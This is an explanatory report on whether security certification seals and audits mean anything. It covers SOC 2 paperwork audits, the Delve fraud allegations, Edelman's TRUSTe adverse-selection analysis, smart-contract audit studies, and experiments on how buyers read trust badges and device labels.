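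The invoicing firm can limit the scope to the compulsory category and accept the tool's standard policies and list of controls. The accounting firm, which competes on speed and price, can reuse the tests from its last client. The customer's purchasing department can then file the report without reading it. The report can be worthless even if nobody lies. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, says in the same article that any five reports from some firms are identical except for the client's logo.

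A high volume of reports is also a warning sign. Some of the marketing hints at thousands a year. An accounting firm with ten examiners, each working 1,800 hours a year, would have an average of nine hours per report if it signed 2,000 a year.

A tool vendor that refers many clients to an accounting firm can put pressure on it. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. The vendor may sell the examination as part of a package and set its price, fix the deadline regardless of what the auditor finds, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. Some contracts forbid the auditor and vendor to disparage each other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a problem with the vendor's tool.

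The critics also have an interest, because they work for established firms that are losing business to cheaper rivals. Some of what they call corner-cutting may be efficiency. But a price below the cost of the tests, like the one pollution auditors in Gujarat charged, does suggest a paperwork check.

### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a compliance start-up, of large-scale fakery. Two MIT dropouts founded the company in 2023. It sold software that it said used AI to get companies through SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and other frameworks in days. It had reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

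DeepDelver (2026), who claims to work for a former client of Delve and to have investigated with other clients, alleges in *Delve* that the company supplied fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. DeepDelver describes being offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a web page listing security measures before any work had been done. During negotiations, the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 and came to include ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company says it got only an automated scan.

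The strongest evidence comes from a spreadsheet that anyone with the address could open, which linked to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, and 493 contained the same sentence about scanning devices. All 259 type 2 reports stated that the auditor couldn't test whether the client deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period.

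Some of the drafts were duplicates or trial runs. But even if only 200 belonged to separate clients, and each had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 200 did so would be about 1 in 28,500. The sentence was almost certainly part of a template. Templates are normal in the parts of a report that describe a company's systems, but test results should come from testing that company.

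Delve denies the allegations. In an e-mail that DeepDelver reprints, its chief executive called the claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid, but confirmed that a document with customer information and links to draft reports had been publicly accessible. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In early April it wrote "We have never signed an audit report" and said that independent auditors review the evidence, Infinity Compliance reports. Accorp, the audit firm named on most of the leaked reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog of Development Corporate, a consultancy.

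The leak and the shared text are well established, while the fraud is an allegation that Corporate Compliance Insights describes as unproven. The main unanswered question is whether the auditors tested anything before they signed. DeepDelver compared a few drafts with the final reports and found the same wording, which counts against the auditors but doesn't settle the question. The auditors' working files would settle it, because auditors record what they tested there.

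Before any finding was made, Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed it, parted ways, and clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to competitors. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal risk.

### How the accounting profession responded

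The accountants' journal published its warning about fast and easy reports on 1 February, more than six weeks before DeepDelver's post. After the post, the AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it didn't name. It promised action against any members who had broken professional standards and said it refers unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants.

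The most practical change is in peer review, in which accounting firms inspect one another's work. Reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, since a boilerplate report can look fine on its own. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance under which a reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may pull about five reports signed by different partners and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't examine each client properly. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review finished reports.

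This check would be easy to apply to any seal. If a certifier published the test results for every product, outsiders could compare them without waiting for a leak.

But peer review does not cover firms that never enrolled or have no licence, and buyers seldom check whether a firm is enrolled or licensed.

### What compliance rules can achieve

Certification may still be useful even if some certificates are bad. Pawlicki argues that most SOC reports come from competent firms doing the job properly. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, adds that companies that care about security use an auditor's findings to improve their controls. Both have a stake in SOC 2, but it is plausible that audits improve security. For example, a firm that has to show an auditor its list of former employees' accounts will probably delete some of them before the audit.

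Common rules can also help where buyers can't tell careful sellers from careless ones, because the careless ones can no longer undercut the rest by skipping security. Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind the seven US security compliance regimes they compared, in fields such as nuclear power, chemical plants, the electric grid, health records and payment cards. They conclude that a working regime needs clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, penalties, and an organisation with enough authority and expertise.

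The cases show what happens when one of these is missing. The electricity industry ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it, so the industry body asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005. In health care, the number of federal investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while data breaches rose sharply. A government inspector also found the audits too narrow to show whether providers protected electronic records. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, was so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't approved. Cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update.

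Mitch and colleagues couldn't say which regime produces the best security, because companies publish too little about how secure they are. Their comparison is therefore good evidence about how compliance schemes break down, but weak evidence that the schemes prevent breaches.

They also sketch an industry-led security certificate for AI developers, with outside audits and a public register of holders. They expect it to be the weakest of their three designs, because a voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements mild enough for companies to join. A lab-branded seal for software would face the same pressure, and the only penalty would be losing the seal.

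### Reading all the evidence, and forging it

An auditor working by hand can check only a sample. Suppose the invoicing firm made 1,000 code changes last year and ten of them had no second approval. An auditor who picks 25 at random has a 22% chance of seeing any of the ten. A model could read all 1,000 records overnight and find all ten, though someone would need to confirm from its log that it had opened every record.

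A model that reads all the records can also make comparisons that nobody had time for. For example, it could check approvals against the holiday calendar and find that an engineer approved 14 changes during two weeks of leave. This is probably AI's most useful contribution to these audits, because it tests the firm's ordinary records in a way the firm didn't prepare for.

The same models can write false evidence. Blake Oliver, an accountant who hosts a podcast on the profession, asks in *Earn Free CPE* what a real SOC 2 report means if AI can produce convincing documents cheaply. The forgery alleged at Delve was cruder. DeepDelver complained partly that the product contained hardly any AI, and the leaked drafts were recognizable because they repeated the same sentence with the same missing word. A language model could write different board minutes for every client, each mentioning the right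 products and people, and peer reviewers who compared five such reports would find nothing suspicious.

The auditor needs evidence that the seller can't easily edit, because reading more documents won't help if the seller wrote them all. For the approval rule, the auditor can log in to the service that hosts the seller's code and download the history directly, or watch an engineer try to release an unapproved change. The auditor can also check with outsiders, for example by asking the firm that supposedly carried out a penetration test whether it did.

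If an AI lab runs this kind of audit, the model it uses to review an applicant's evidence might also have written that evidence. The lab could search its own records for signs of this, but customers would probably dislike the search, and an applicant could avoid detection by using a rival's model.

### Questions that expose a paperwork check

A buyer can ask the seller questions that are easy to answer after a real test and hard to answer otherwise. The table gives hypothetical answers from the invoicing firm.

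| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the auditor examine, and when? | "The web program, the mobile app and the servers that store bank details, from January to June. The payment provider has its own report." | "Our whole company is SOC 2 certified." |
| How did the auditor check that a second engineer approves changes? | "They took the full list of 620 changes from our code host and chose 40 themselves." | "We uploaded our change policy and a screenshot." |
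| What went wrong? | "Two of the 40 had no approval. The code host now blocks such changes." | "Nothing. We passed with flying colours." |
| What couldn't the auditor test? | "Our recovery plan for losing a data centre, because we haven't lost one. We ran a drill in May." | "I'd have to ask our compliance tool." |
| Who tried to break in? | "Two outside testers, over four days. Here is their summary." | "Our scanner runs every night." |
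| How did you find the auditor? | "We interviewed three firms and read their latest peer reviews." | "The audit came with the software." |

No single bad answer proves much. Some well-run firms get reports that list no problems, and a firm can find a good auditor through a software vendor. Six bad answers would be a good reason to ask to speak with the auditor.

The questions about the sample and the failures are the hardest to bluff, because the answers should match the report. A type 2 report lists each control with the auditor's test and its result. A buyer can look at the verbs in the test descriptions. "Inspected the approvals for 40 changes" describes a test, while "inquired of management" means the auditor asked and relied on the reply. The buyer can also compare the categories the seller claims with the controls the auditor tested. DeepDelver found one report in which the company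 claimed all five categories but the auditor tested only security.

Sellers can also lie when they answer questions, so the buyer should check some answers with other sources. State boards can confirm whether the accountant is licensed, and the accounting firm can confirm whether it issued the report.

DeepDelver's account includes anecdotal evidence that it helps when customers ask for specific documents. Many large customers never looked at the company's report, and those sales went through. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, neither of which the company could honestly supply. It lost several deals and began doing the security work properly to save the rest.

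A customer who pays $1,000 a year for invoicing software will rarely get answers to the six questions. SOC 2 reports are meant for readers who know the system and have a reason to see them, so the seller may refuse to send one, and few small businesses would have time to read it. A certifier could ask the questions once for everybody, check the answers against the auditor's records, and publish them beside the seal.

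## Checking whether sealed products are safer than unsealed ones

Good answers to those questions show that an auditor did some real work, but not whether products with the seal are safer than products without it. Even a careful certifier can't control who applies, and the sellers most eager for a seal may be the ones who deserve it least, a problem economists call adverse selection.

### The condition a seal has to meet

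Before seeing a seal, a buyer has some idea of how common good products are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a sealed product is good:

P(good | seal) = P(seal | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(seal | good) × P(good) + P(seal | bad) × P(bad)]

Here P(good) is the share of all products that are good, and P(seal | good) is the share of good products that carry the seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used the rule to work out when a seal should raise a buyer's confidence. That happens when the left side is greater than P(good). Dividing both sides by P(good) shows that P(seal | good) must then be greater than the expression in square brackets, which is the share of all products that carry the seal. That share always lies between P(seal | good) and P(seal | bad), so the condition comes down to

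P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad).

Good products must obtain the seal more often than bad ones. Edelman proves that this is true exactly when sealed products are good more often than unsealed ones, and this second condition is easier to check.

In the invented market where half the invoicing products are sound and half leak, the rule gives these results.

| Sound products with the seal | Leaky products with the seal | Chance that a sealed product is sound |
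|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |

In the last row, a buyer would do better to avoid products with the seal, even though it looks exclusive because only one product in five has it.

### TRUSTe's certified websites

TRUSTe, then a nonprofit, sold website operators a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman checked which of about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider, appeared on TRUSTe's member list. He judged whether sites were trustworthy using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited and tested websites. The software entered a new e-mail address into each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links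 to bad sites.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Share holding the seal | 0.17% | 0.38% | |

Untrustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal more than twice as often as trustworthy ones, so the seal failed the test. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal, but only slightly, since about 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy.

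The comparison could be unfair if certified sites differed from the rest in other ways, so Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether a site's address ended in .com or .org. Certified sites still did worse. He also considered that TRUSTe's customers tended to run sites with forms and downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than plain text pages can. When he compared only sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the seal shrank by about a third but remained negative and statistically significant.

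Edelman suspected that the seal had got worse over time, and checked using old copies of TRUSTe's member list from the Internet Archive. None of the members listed in 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.41% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The 2006 rate is lower than 5.4% because it covers every member, including those outside the internet provider's ranking. The 1998 result is weak evidence because the longer of that year's two lists had only 61 sites, and at the 2.5% rate of ordinary sites, a list that short would contain no bad ones about a fifth of the time. The rise from 1.77% of 1,467 members in January 2000 is stronger evidence. But Edelman had only current ratings and assumed that sites hadn't changed, so the earlier counts may miss bad sites that closed before 2006.

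### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants fail on average and that every certified site has to change something before it gets the seal. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe judged whether sites disclosed what they did with personal data and gave visitors a choice, and a site could meet those rules while sending its users hundreds of e-mails a week.

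This objection to the measure is fair. Edelman responds that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also cites evidence on privacy, which TRUSTe does certify. LaRose and Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' privacy policies allowed more invasive data collection than other sites' policies did. An earlier draft, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2006), mentions a more favorable study of only 34 well-known sites, in which Jamal, Maier and Sunder found that seals tended to deliver what they promised.

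Edelman himself sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which rated websites and so stood to gain if people lost faith in TRUSTe. He disclosed this in the paper and on his blog. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* adds that the security firm McAfee had bought SiteAdvisor by then. Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly because Edelman had agreed not to name the internet provider that supplied the ranking.

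Edelman's examples are harder to dispute. In one test, signing up at Maxmoolah.com, which offered "free" gifts, brought 485 e-mails a week. TRUSTe replied that Maxmoolah was no longer in the programme, but Edelman noted in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that the site had held the seal for at least 13 months.

TRUSTe's best defence came in a comment under its reply, where its marketing director, Carolyn Hodge, wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out the bad guys and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A seal can make companies change even if sealed sites are no safer than unsealed ones. Suppose 10% of applicants were untrustworthy when they applied, and TRUSTe's demands reduced this to 5.4%. That would improve the web, but the sealed sites would still be worse than average, and a visitor deciding whether to enter an e-mail address needs to know that 5.4% of them are untrustworthy.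 TRUSTe also didn't publish the changes it required, so nobody could tell how much they helped.

### BBBOnLine, a stricter seal

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a network of local bureaus that handle complaints about companies, ran a privacy seal called BBBOnLine that competed with TRUSTe's. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in Edelman's sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy. Applicants had to join their local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policies and practices. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' self-assessments.

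The gap between BBBOnLine's 1.0% and TRUSTe's 5.4% is too wide to be luck, but it is less clear that BBBOnLine's seal was better than no seal. At the rate for ordinary sites, about seven of 287 sites would be bad, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Edelman also found no statistically significant effect in his regressions. He writes that the favourable result holds among complex sites, but the coefficient he reports for them is negative and also not significant.

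BBBOnLine's strictness kept its privacy seal programme small. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, while TRUSTe's logo was on more than 2,400 sites, according to Datamation. After Edelman finished a draft of his paper, the BBB closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The BBB's other seal, for reliability, had some 50,000 members. It scrutinised each one less, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members.

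An AI audit could ease this trade-off, because a model can read the code of thousands of products without a backlog. But Edelman attributes the BBB's success partly to evaluators who were close to the applicants and could judge them better. A lab that audits only code would not keep out a dishonest seller whose code is clean.

### Why a seal that fails the test can survive

If visitors learned that a seal meant nothing, they would ignore it, and sites would stop paying for it. Yet TRUSTe had lasted a decade when Edelman tested it. He offers several explanations for why it lasted, most fully in the 2006 draft.

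The simplest reason a seal can stay trusted after its standard drops is that people learn slowly. In Edelman's model, a certifier starts with good members and then lowers its standard, and visitors' beliefs move only part of the way towards the truth each period. Suppose the worst sealed site's score has dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 out of 1, and visitors trust the seal as long as they believe that score is at least 0.6. If they give their old belief 80% of the weight each year and the truth 20%, they keep trusting the seal for four years. If they give their old belief 95%, they trust it for fourteen.

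Slow learning explains how a seal can become weak, but not how sealed sites can be worse than the rest. For that, good sites must stay away. Edelman's second model assumes that some visitors are naive and that new ones keep arriving. A site buys the seal if

*n* × *π* × *p* × *r* > *c*

where *n* is its yearly number of visitors, *π* its profit on a sale, *p* the share of visitors who are naive, *r* the amount by which the seal raises a naive visitor's chance of buying, and *c* the yearly cost of the seal.

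Suppose an invoicing firm has 40,000 visitors a year, half of them naive, and a $50,000 seal makes each naive visitor one percentage point more likely to buy. The seal would bring in 200 extra customers at $1,000 each. Before paying for the seal, a firm that spends $800 a year per customer on a sound product would gain $40,000, and a firm that spends $300 on a leaky one would gain $140,000. If the audit can't tell the two products apart, only the firm with the leaky product would buy the seal. A famous firm would also gain little, because its visitors already trust it.

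Edelman's remaining explanation is that large companies founded TRUSTe partly because they preferred private certification to the privacy regulation that the Federal Trade Commission was threatening. That gave them a reason to support it whether or not visitors learned anything from it. An AI lab facing a law that would require audits could have the same reason to support a weak seal.

### Audited and unaudited smart contracts

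Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold customers' money. They are the best recent setting for repeating Edelman's test, because the audits are voluntary, many audit reports are public, and large thefts are hard to hide. The results so far conflict.

*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on such projects, found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited projects (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). It concludes that an audit can cut the chance of an attack by a factor of four. But the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups, and a team that pays for an audit may be more careful in other ways.

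Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, studied 4,108 projects launched between 2020 and 2025, of which 46% had an audit before launch. About 4% were hacked within six months. Audited projects were, if anything, more likely to be hacked, even after controlling for size, funding and design. Landsman and colleagues attribute this to selection, because projects with risky designs, such as those that rely on outside price data, were more likely to buy an audit. Unlike some of TRUSTe's members, the teams behind these projects aren't necessarily dishonest, but selection skews the raw comparison in the same way.

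A comparison that matched each audited project with a similar unaudited one found no significant difference in the odds of a hack. The estimate allows for anything from about 18% lower odds to 62% higher, so if the matching was good, a halving of the odds should have shown up. Another estimate relied on the FBI's August 2022 advice that investors check whether a project had been audited, which pushed some projects to get an audit, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from a large harm.

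Landsman and colleagues are more positive about the auditors with the largest market shares, but their results vary by method. The simplest comparison shows more hacks among those auditors' clients, a correction for selection shows no difference, and two other methods show fewer hacks. One of those two relies on the release of ChatGPT, which made teams with public code less likely to hire an expensive auditor. This method is valid only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely through the choice of auditor, but those teams could also use ChatGPT to find their own bugs. The evidence for bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find in a running product, is somewhat better, because projects with one had fewer hacks even in the simple comparison.

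The study also suggests that customers forget quickly. After attackers hacked a project, its auditor lost about a fifth of its market share within three months, but the loss was no longer statistically significant after six months.

### Which failures to count

Beyer (2026), who works for an audit firm, found in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* that 105 of 218 hacked projects (48%) had at least one public audit. That figure alone can't show whether audits work, because testing a seal also requires knowing how many of the products that didn't fail had it. If 80% of the projects that weren't hacked had an audit, audited projects would have been hacked less often than unaudited ones, and if only 20% did, they would have been hacked more often.

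Beyer's data are more useful for showing what audits leave out. About half of the money was lost through stolen keys, phishing and other routes that a code review doesn't cover. In the largest theft, attackers took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking the people who approve transfers. Auditors had checked the contract but not the screen those people used to approve transfers.

A test of a lab's seal should report two numbers, one for failures of the kind the seal covers and one for all serious failures. The first shows whether the seal's claim held up, and the second shows whether buyers were much safer overall. The scope of the audit will differ between products unless the certifier fixes it. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, which examined 160 smart-contract audit reports from 26 firms, found wide differences in how they defined scope, labelled severity and verified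 fixes. Whoever runs the test needs to record all three for each product, along with the version the auditor saw.

Reported breaches are a poor measure of safety for ordinary software. A firm with good logs will discover more of its breaches than a careless one, and a certifier may require sealed firms to report theirs when unsealed firms don't have to, so a good seal would look bad. A better method is for outside testers to examine both groups without knowing which products carry the seal, much as SiteAdvisor's software treated every site alike. Getting permission to test is an obstacle, as Van Goethem and colleagues found, but testers can avoid some of the need for it by checking signs visible from outside, as that team did for its matched comparison, or by opening ordinary customer accounts.

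Nearly 80% of the hacks in Landsman and colleagues' data came within six months of launch, so a test that began in a product's second year would miss most of them. The certifier may grant a seal some time after launch, when the worst products may already have failed. The comparison should therefore track each sealed product from the day it gets the seal, alongside an unsealed product of the same age that hasn't failed by that day.

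### Which products to compare

Comparing all sealed products with all unsealed ones shows what a buyer should infer from the seal alone. Comparing each sealed product with a similar unsealed one shows what the seal adds to what the buyer can already see. For the invoicing firm, a good match would be a product of similar age and price, with a similar number of customers, that also stores bank details. Matching on the number of open flaws would be a mistake, because audits are supposed to help by getting flaws fixed, and the match would hide that benefit.

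Neither comparison shows whether the audit caused the difference. A certifier with more applicants than it can handle could find out by randomly choosing which to audit this year and which next year, then having the same testers examine both groups before the second group is audited. It could also compare the products it passed with those it refused. If the refused products do just as well, the audit isn't separating safer products from less safe ones.

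Products that lose the seal must stay in the sealed group. Two of Edelman's examples, Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, had left TRUSTe's programme by the time TRUSTe replied. Running the test on the new list would have made sealed sites look safer, although visitors had relied on the old list for months.

### How many products the test needs

Serious failures are rare, so a test that counts them needs many products. The table uses a common standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The 4% is the rate at which attackers hacked smart-contract projects, and the other rates are invented.

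| What the test counts | Unsealed products | Sealed products | Products needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks within six months | 4% | 1% | 420 |
| Hacks within six months | 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| Hacks within six months | 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| At least one serious flaw that testers find | 60% | 40% | 95 |

A certifier with 500 sealed products could barely detect whether they were hacked half as often as unsealed ones, and only if it compared each sealed product with about five unsealed ones. Searching for flaws requires far fewer products because many more products have a flaw than get hacked, so it is the realistic choice for a new seal. At $30,000 an audit, testing 95 products in each group would cost $5.7 million, so a small certifier would need cheaper tests or partners to share the cost.

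### Who should hold the data

The certifier knows which products it passed, refused and dropped, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. A rival has the opposite interest, as Edelman's tie to SiteAdvisor shows. A university or a regulator would be better placed to hold the data. The certifier would give the holder every decision with its date, including refusals, which the holder could count without naming the firms. The holder should publish its method before it sees any results, and the lab should not be able to block publication.

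A lab that won't go that far can still publish a dated list of every product it has sealed, with the scope of each seal and the date of any withdrawal. Outsiders could test smart-contract audits mainly because the auditors published their reports. Someone other than the lab should keep copies of the list. TRUSTe said a database error had put FunWebProducts, one of Edelman's four examples, on its public member list. Edelman found that some of the sites listed by mistake had been there for 17 months or longer.

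## Finding out what buyers read into a seal

Most buyers will never open a public list of sealed products. They'll see a small logo near the price, which may or may not reassure them, regardless of how good the audit was. Researchers have measured this effect by switching seals on and off in online shops.

### Two experiments in online shops

In *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing*, Özpolat, Gao and colleagues (2013) studied 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer and found strong evidence that a seal made a purchase more likely. A large seal provider ran the experiments, showing its logo to randomly chosen shoppers and hiding it from others.

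The second experiment was much larger. For his doctoral dissertation, *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, Özpolat (2011) analysed 288,169 shopping carts filled at 493 online shops between January and October 2007. Shoppers completed 25.1% of the carts when they could see the seal and 23.3% when they couldn't, so the seal led to about 7.5% more purchases. With so many carts, luck can't explain the difference.

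Özpolat estimates that the seal raised the odds of a purchase (completed carts divided by abandoned ones) by 15.49% for an average cart at a shop of average size, compared with about 10% based on the raw rates. He calculates that a shop with $1 million in yearly sales would sell $112,000 more, while the gain based on the raw rates would be about $75,000. Even the lower figure would justify buying most seals. A shop that keeps 10% of its extra sales as profit would gain $7,500 a year, and the most expensive website seal that Van Goethem and colleagues tested in 2014 cost $2,388.

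Seal sellers have claimed larger effects. Özpolat cites claims of 20% from VeriSign, 10% from buySAFE and up to 29% from TRUSTe. Sellers can choose which success stories to publish, so the experiment is a better guide.

The effect varied a lot between shops and between shoppers. The table applies Özpolat's estimates to a few cases. The customer figures come from a separate calculation on the 137,162 carts whose owners had typed in an e-mail address.

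| Case | Change in the odds of a purchase when the seal was visible |
|---|---|
| Shop with almost no sales | +32% |
| Average shop, $1.48 million in sales | +15% |
| Shop with $3.21 million in sales | About 0 |
| New customer | +48% |
| Customer with three earlier purchases at the shop | +7% |

The seal substituted for a reputation, so it helped most when the shopper had nothing else to judge the shop by. The customer figures are less reliable than the shop figures, because seeing the seal may have persuaded some people to enter their address. The published version of the study, *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015), also reports that seals helped more with expensive carts, but only in the later stages of shopping.

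They also report that more than two seals can lower sales. In the dissertation, the best number was 1.9, and a shop that already displayed three other seals did slightly worse than one with none. This evidence is weak because the provider switched only its own seal on and off, while each shop decided how many others to display. Only 3% of the shops had three or more others, and a shop that needs that many logos may have been struggling anyway.

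Before the larger experiment began, the provider had checked the identity, finances and track record of every shop's owner, so each shop was equally trustworthy whether or not the logo was visible. The 7.5% therefore measures the logo's effect on shoppers, and a logo with no checks behind it might have had the same effect.

### A made-up seal that beat real ones

The Baymard Institute, which studies how people use shopping websites, has tested that possibility with surveys. Since 2013 it has asked Americans several times which of a set of badges gives them "the best sense of trust when paying online". Since 2016, the set has included a fake badge that Baymard drew itself. In the 2023 results, which Holst later added to *How Users Perceive Security During the Checkout Flow* (2016), more respondents chose the fake than the seal of any established vendor of website encryption except Norton.

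Norton came first, followed by three seals that certify the business behind a site but are little evidence of its technical security. Google's "Trusted Store" badge did very well even though Google had stopped using it. Holst concludes that people recognise the brand and otherwise mostly want to see some kind of badge.

In *Do Trust Badges Work?*, a marketing blog post, Baradell (2021) writes that DigiCert owns the Norton, Thawte and GeoTrust seals and does the same underlying certification for all three. Yet in the Baymard data he cites, people were nearly 20 times as likely to pick Norton's seal as either of the others.

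That ratio exaggerates the difference in trust, because people could choose only one badge. If everyone found Norton's seal slightly more reassuring than GeoTrust's, Norton would get all the votes. Holst makes the same point about a seal that scored 2.3%. He also discloses that Symantec, which owned Norton at the time, was a Baymard client, though Baymard paid for the survey itself and told no client about it. Unlike the shop experiments, the survey measured a feeling rather than purchases. But an empty badge would be unlikely to beat real ones if people were responding to the checks.

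An older experiment had similar results with WebTrust, a seal that accounting firms granted to websites. *The effects of WebTrust assurance on consumers' web purchase decisions* found that people were more willing to buy when a big firm had issued the seal than when a smaller one had. Removing the seal also had a larger effect than adding it.

Baymard's researchers watched people pay online and found that a page's appearance is only loosely linked to its security. Shoppers thought card fields inside a shaded box were safer than the address fields on the same page, though the site encrypted both in the same way. Some abandoned Amazon and Walmart because a layout bug made them think someone had hacked the site.

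### Security labels on connected devices

Shoppers at a checkout usually see only a logo. Labels for connected devices can also carry grades or facts, as Singapore's do, so experiments with them show whether extra information helps.

Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, asked people to make imaginary purchases of security cameras, smart TVs, thermostats and wearable devices. For each purchase, participants could choose one of three versions, which differed in price, features and whether they carried a label, or buy nothing. The researchers tested seven labels. Three were grades (A, D and G) in the style of energy labels, one was an existing seal of approval for physical security, and three listed facts such as how long the maker would supply security updates.

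People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, for every label but one, which implied weak security. Three of the seven labels had a middling or bad message: the D, the G, and a list of facts that included a short update period and data sharing with other companies. It's a little worrying that at least two of those three still attracted buyers. For two of the labels, people would pay as much as they would for premium features.

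Johnson and colleagues also asked whether a labelled device could resist hacking and concluded that the labels didn't create a false sense of security. This is good news, but someone can know that any device can be hacked and still have no idea what the testers looked at.

People tend to overstate what they would pay when a purchase is hypothetical. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to make the decisions feel real. They showed 180 people lists of paired offers for a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector at different prices, and told them that one of their choices, picked at random, would decide the discount they received. Misstating a preference therefore seemed to risk a discount on the wrong device. The product and the discount did not exist, so the researchers afterwards explained the deception and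 paid everyone $10.

People would still pay significantly more for better security and privacy. But they put the least value on replacing a password with multi-factor authentication, mainly because they found giving a second proof of identity a nuisance. Multi-factor authentication is one of the better protections on the list, so what buyers would pay for a feature is a poor guide to how much it protects them. Participants who understood the information correctly also judged the risks differently and would pay a different premium from those who didn't.

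The most worrying finding for a seal's designer is that people would pay significantly more for a device with no security information than for one whose label disclosed risky practices. They assumed that the device with no information was about as good as others on the market. This seems to conflict with Johnson and colleagues' result, but the risky label in this study showed the least protective option for all five practices, while some of their labels only hinted at a weakness. The finding means that, under a voluntary seal, a seller who publishes an honest list of shortcomings can do worse than a competitor who publishes nothing.

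Evidence from actual sales is more limited. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) found signs that affordable devices sell better when sellers present relevant security and privacy information at the point of purchase, but they couldn't establish what caused the increase.

### The padlock and the company name in browsers

For years, web browsers showed ordinary users a security mark, a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant that nobody between the user and the site could read the traffic. It didn't mean that the site was honest, and criminals could get one for a fake bank site as easily as a bank could for its real one. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants knew precisely what the padlock meant. Google replaced it with a neutral settings icon in its Chrome browser in 2023.

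Extended validation was meant to fill the gap. A company that proved its legal identity got a special certificate, and browsers then showed its name next to the web address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate, so browsers displayed the same name as a well-known payments firm. The checks had worked as designed, since a company of that name did exist, but users would have taken the name to mean that the site belonged to the payments firm. Google found that people behaved much the same when Chrome stopped showing the name, and in 2019 Chrome and Firefox both moved it into a panel that users have to open.

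The browser makers ended up warning people about insecure connections instead of marking secure ones. Chrome has labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" since 2018. A certifier can't do this because it has no way to put a warning on products that never applied. A lab that runs a directory can put warnings on the products in it, as Anthropic does by reminding users that nobody has reviewed a Community connector in depth.

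### Professional buyers read too much into certificates as well

Companies may understand seals better than shoppers do, because they often employ people to check suppliers. Common Criteria is a good test of this because it is a serious and expensive scheme. An accredited laboratory evaluates a security product over months or years, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the scheme publishes the documents.

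In Zorz's interview *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic explains that a certificate means a laboratory evaluated one version of a product, in one configuration, against claims that the vendor wrote down, often from a template for that type of product. The certificate covers only those claims and the way the laboratory tested them, but buyers commonly take it to mean that the product has no vulnerabilities. Certificates under FIPS 140, a US standard for encryption components, are narrower still, covering the component but not the application around it.

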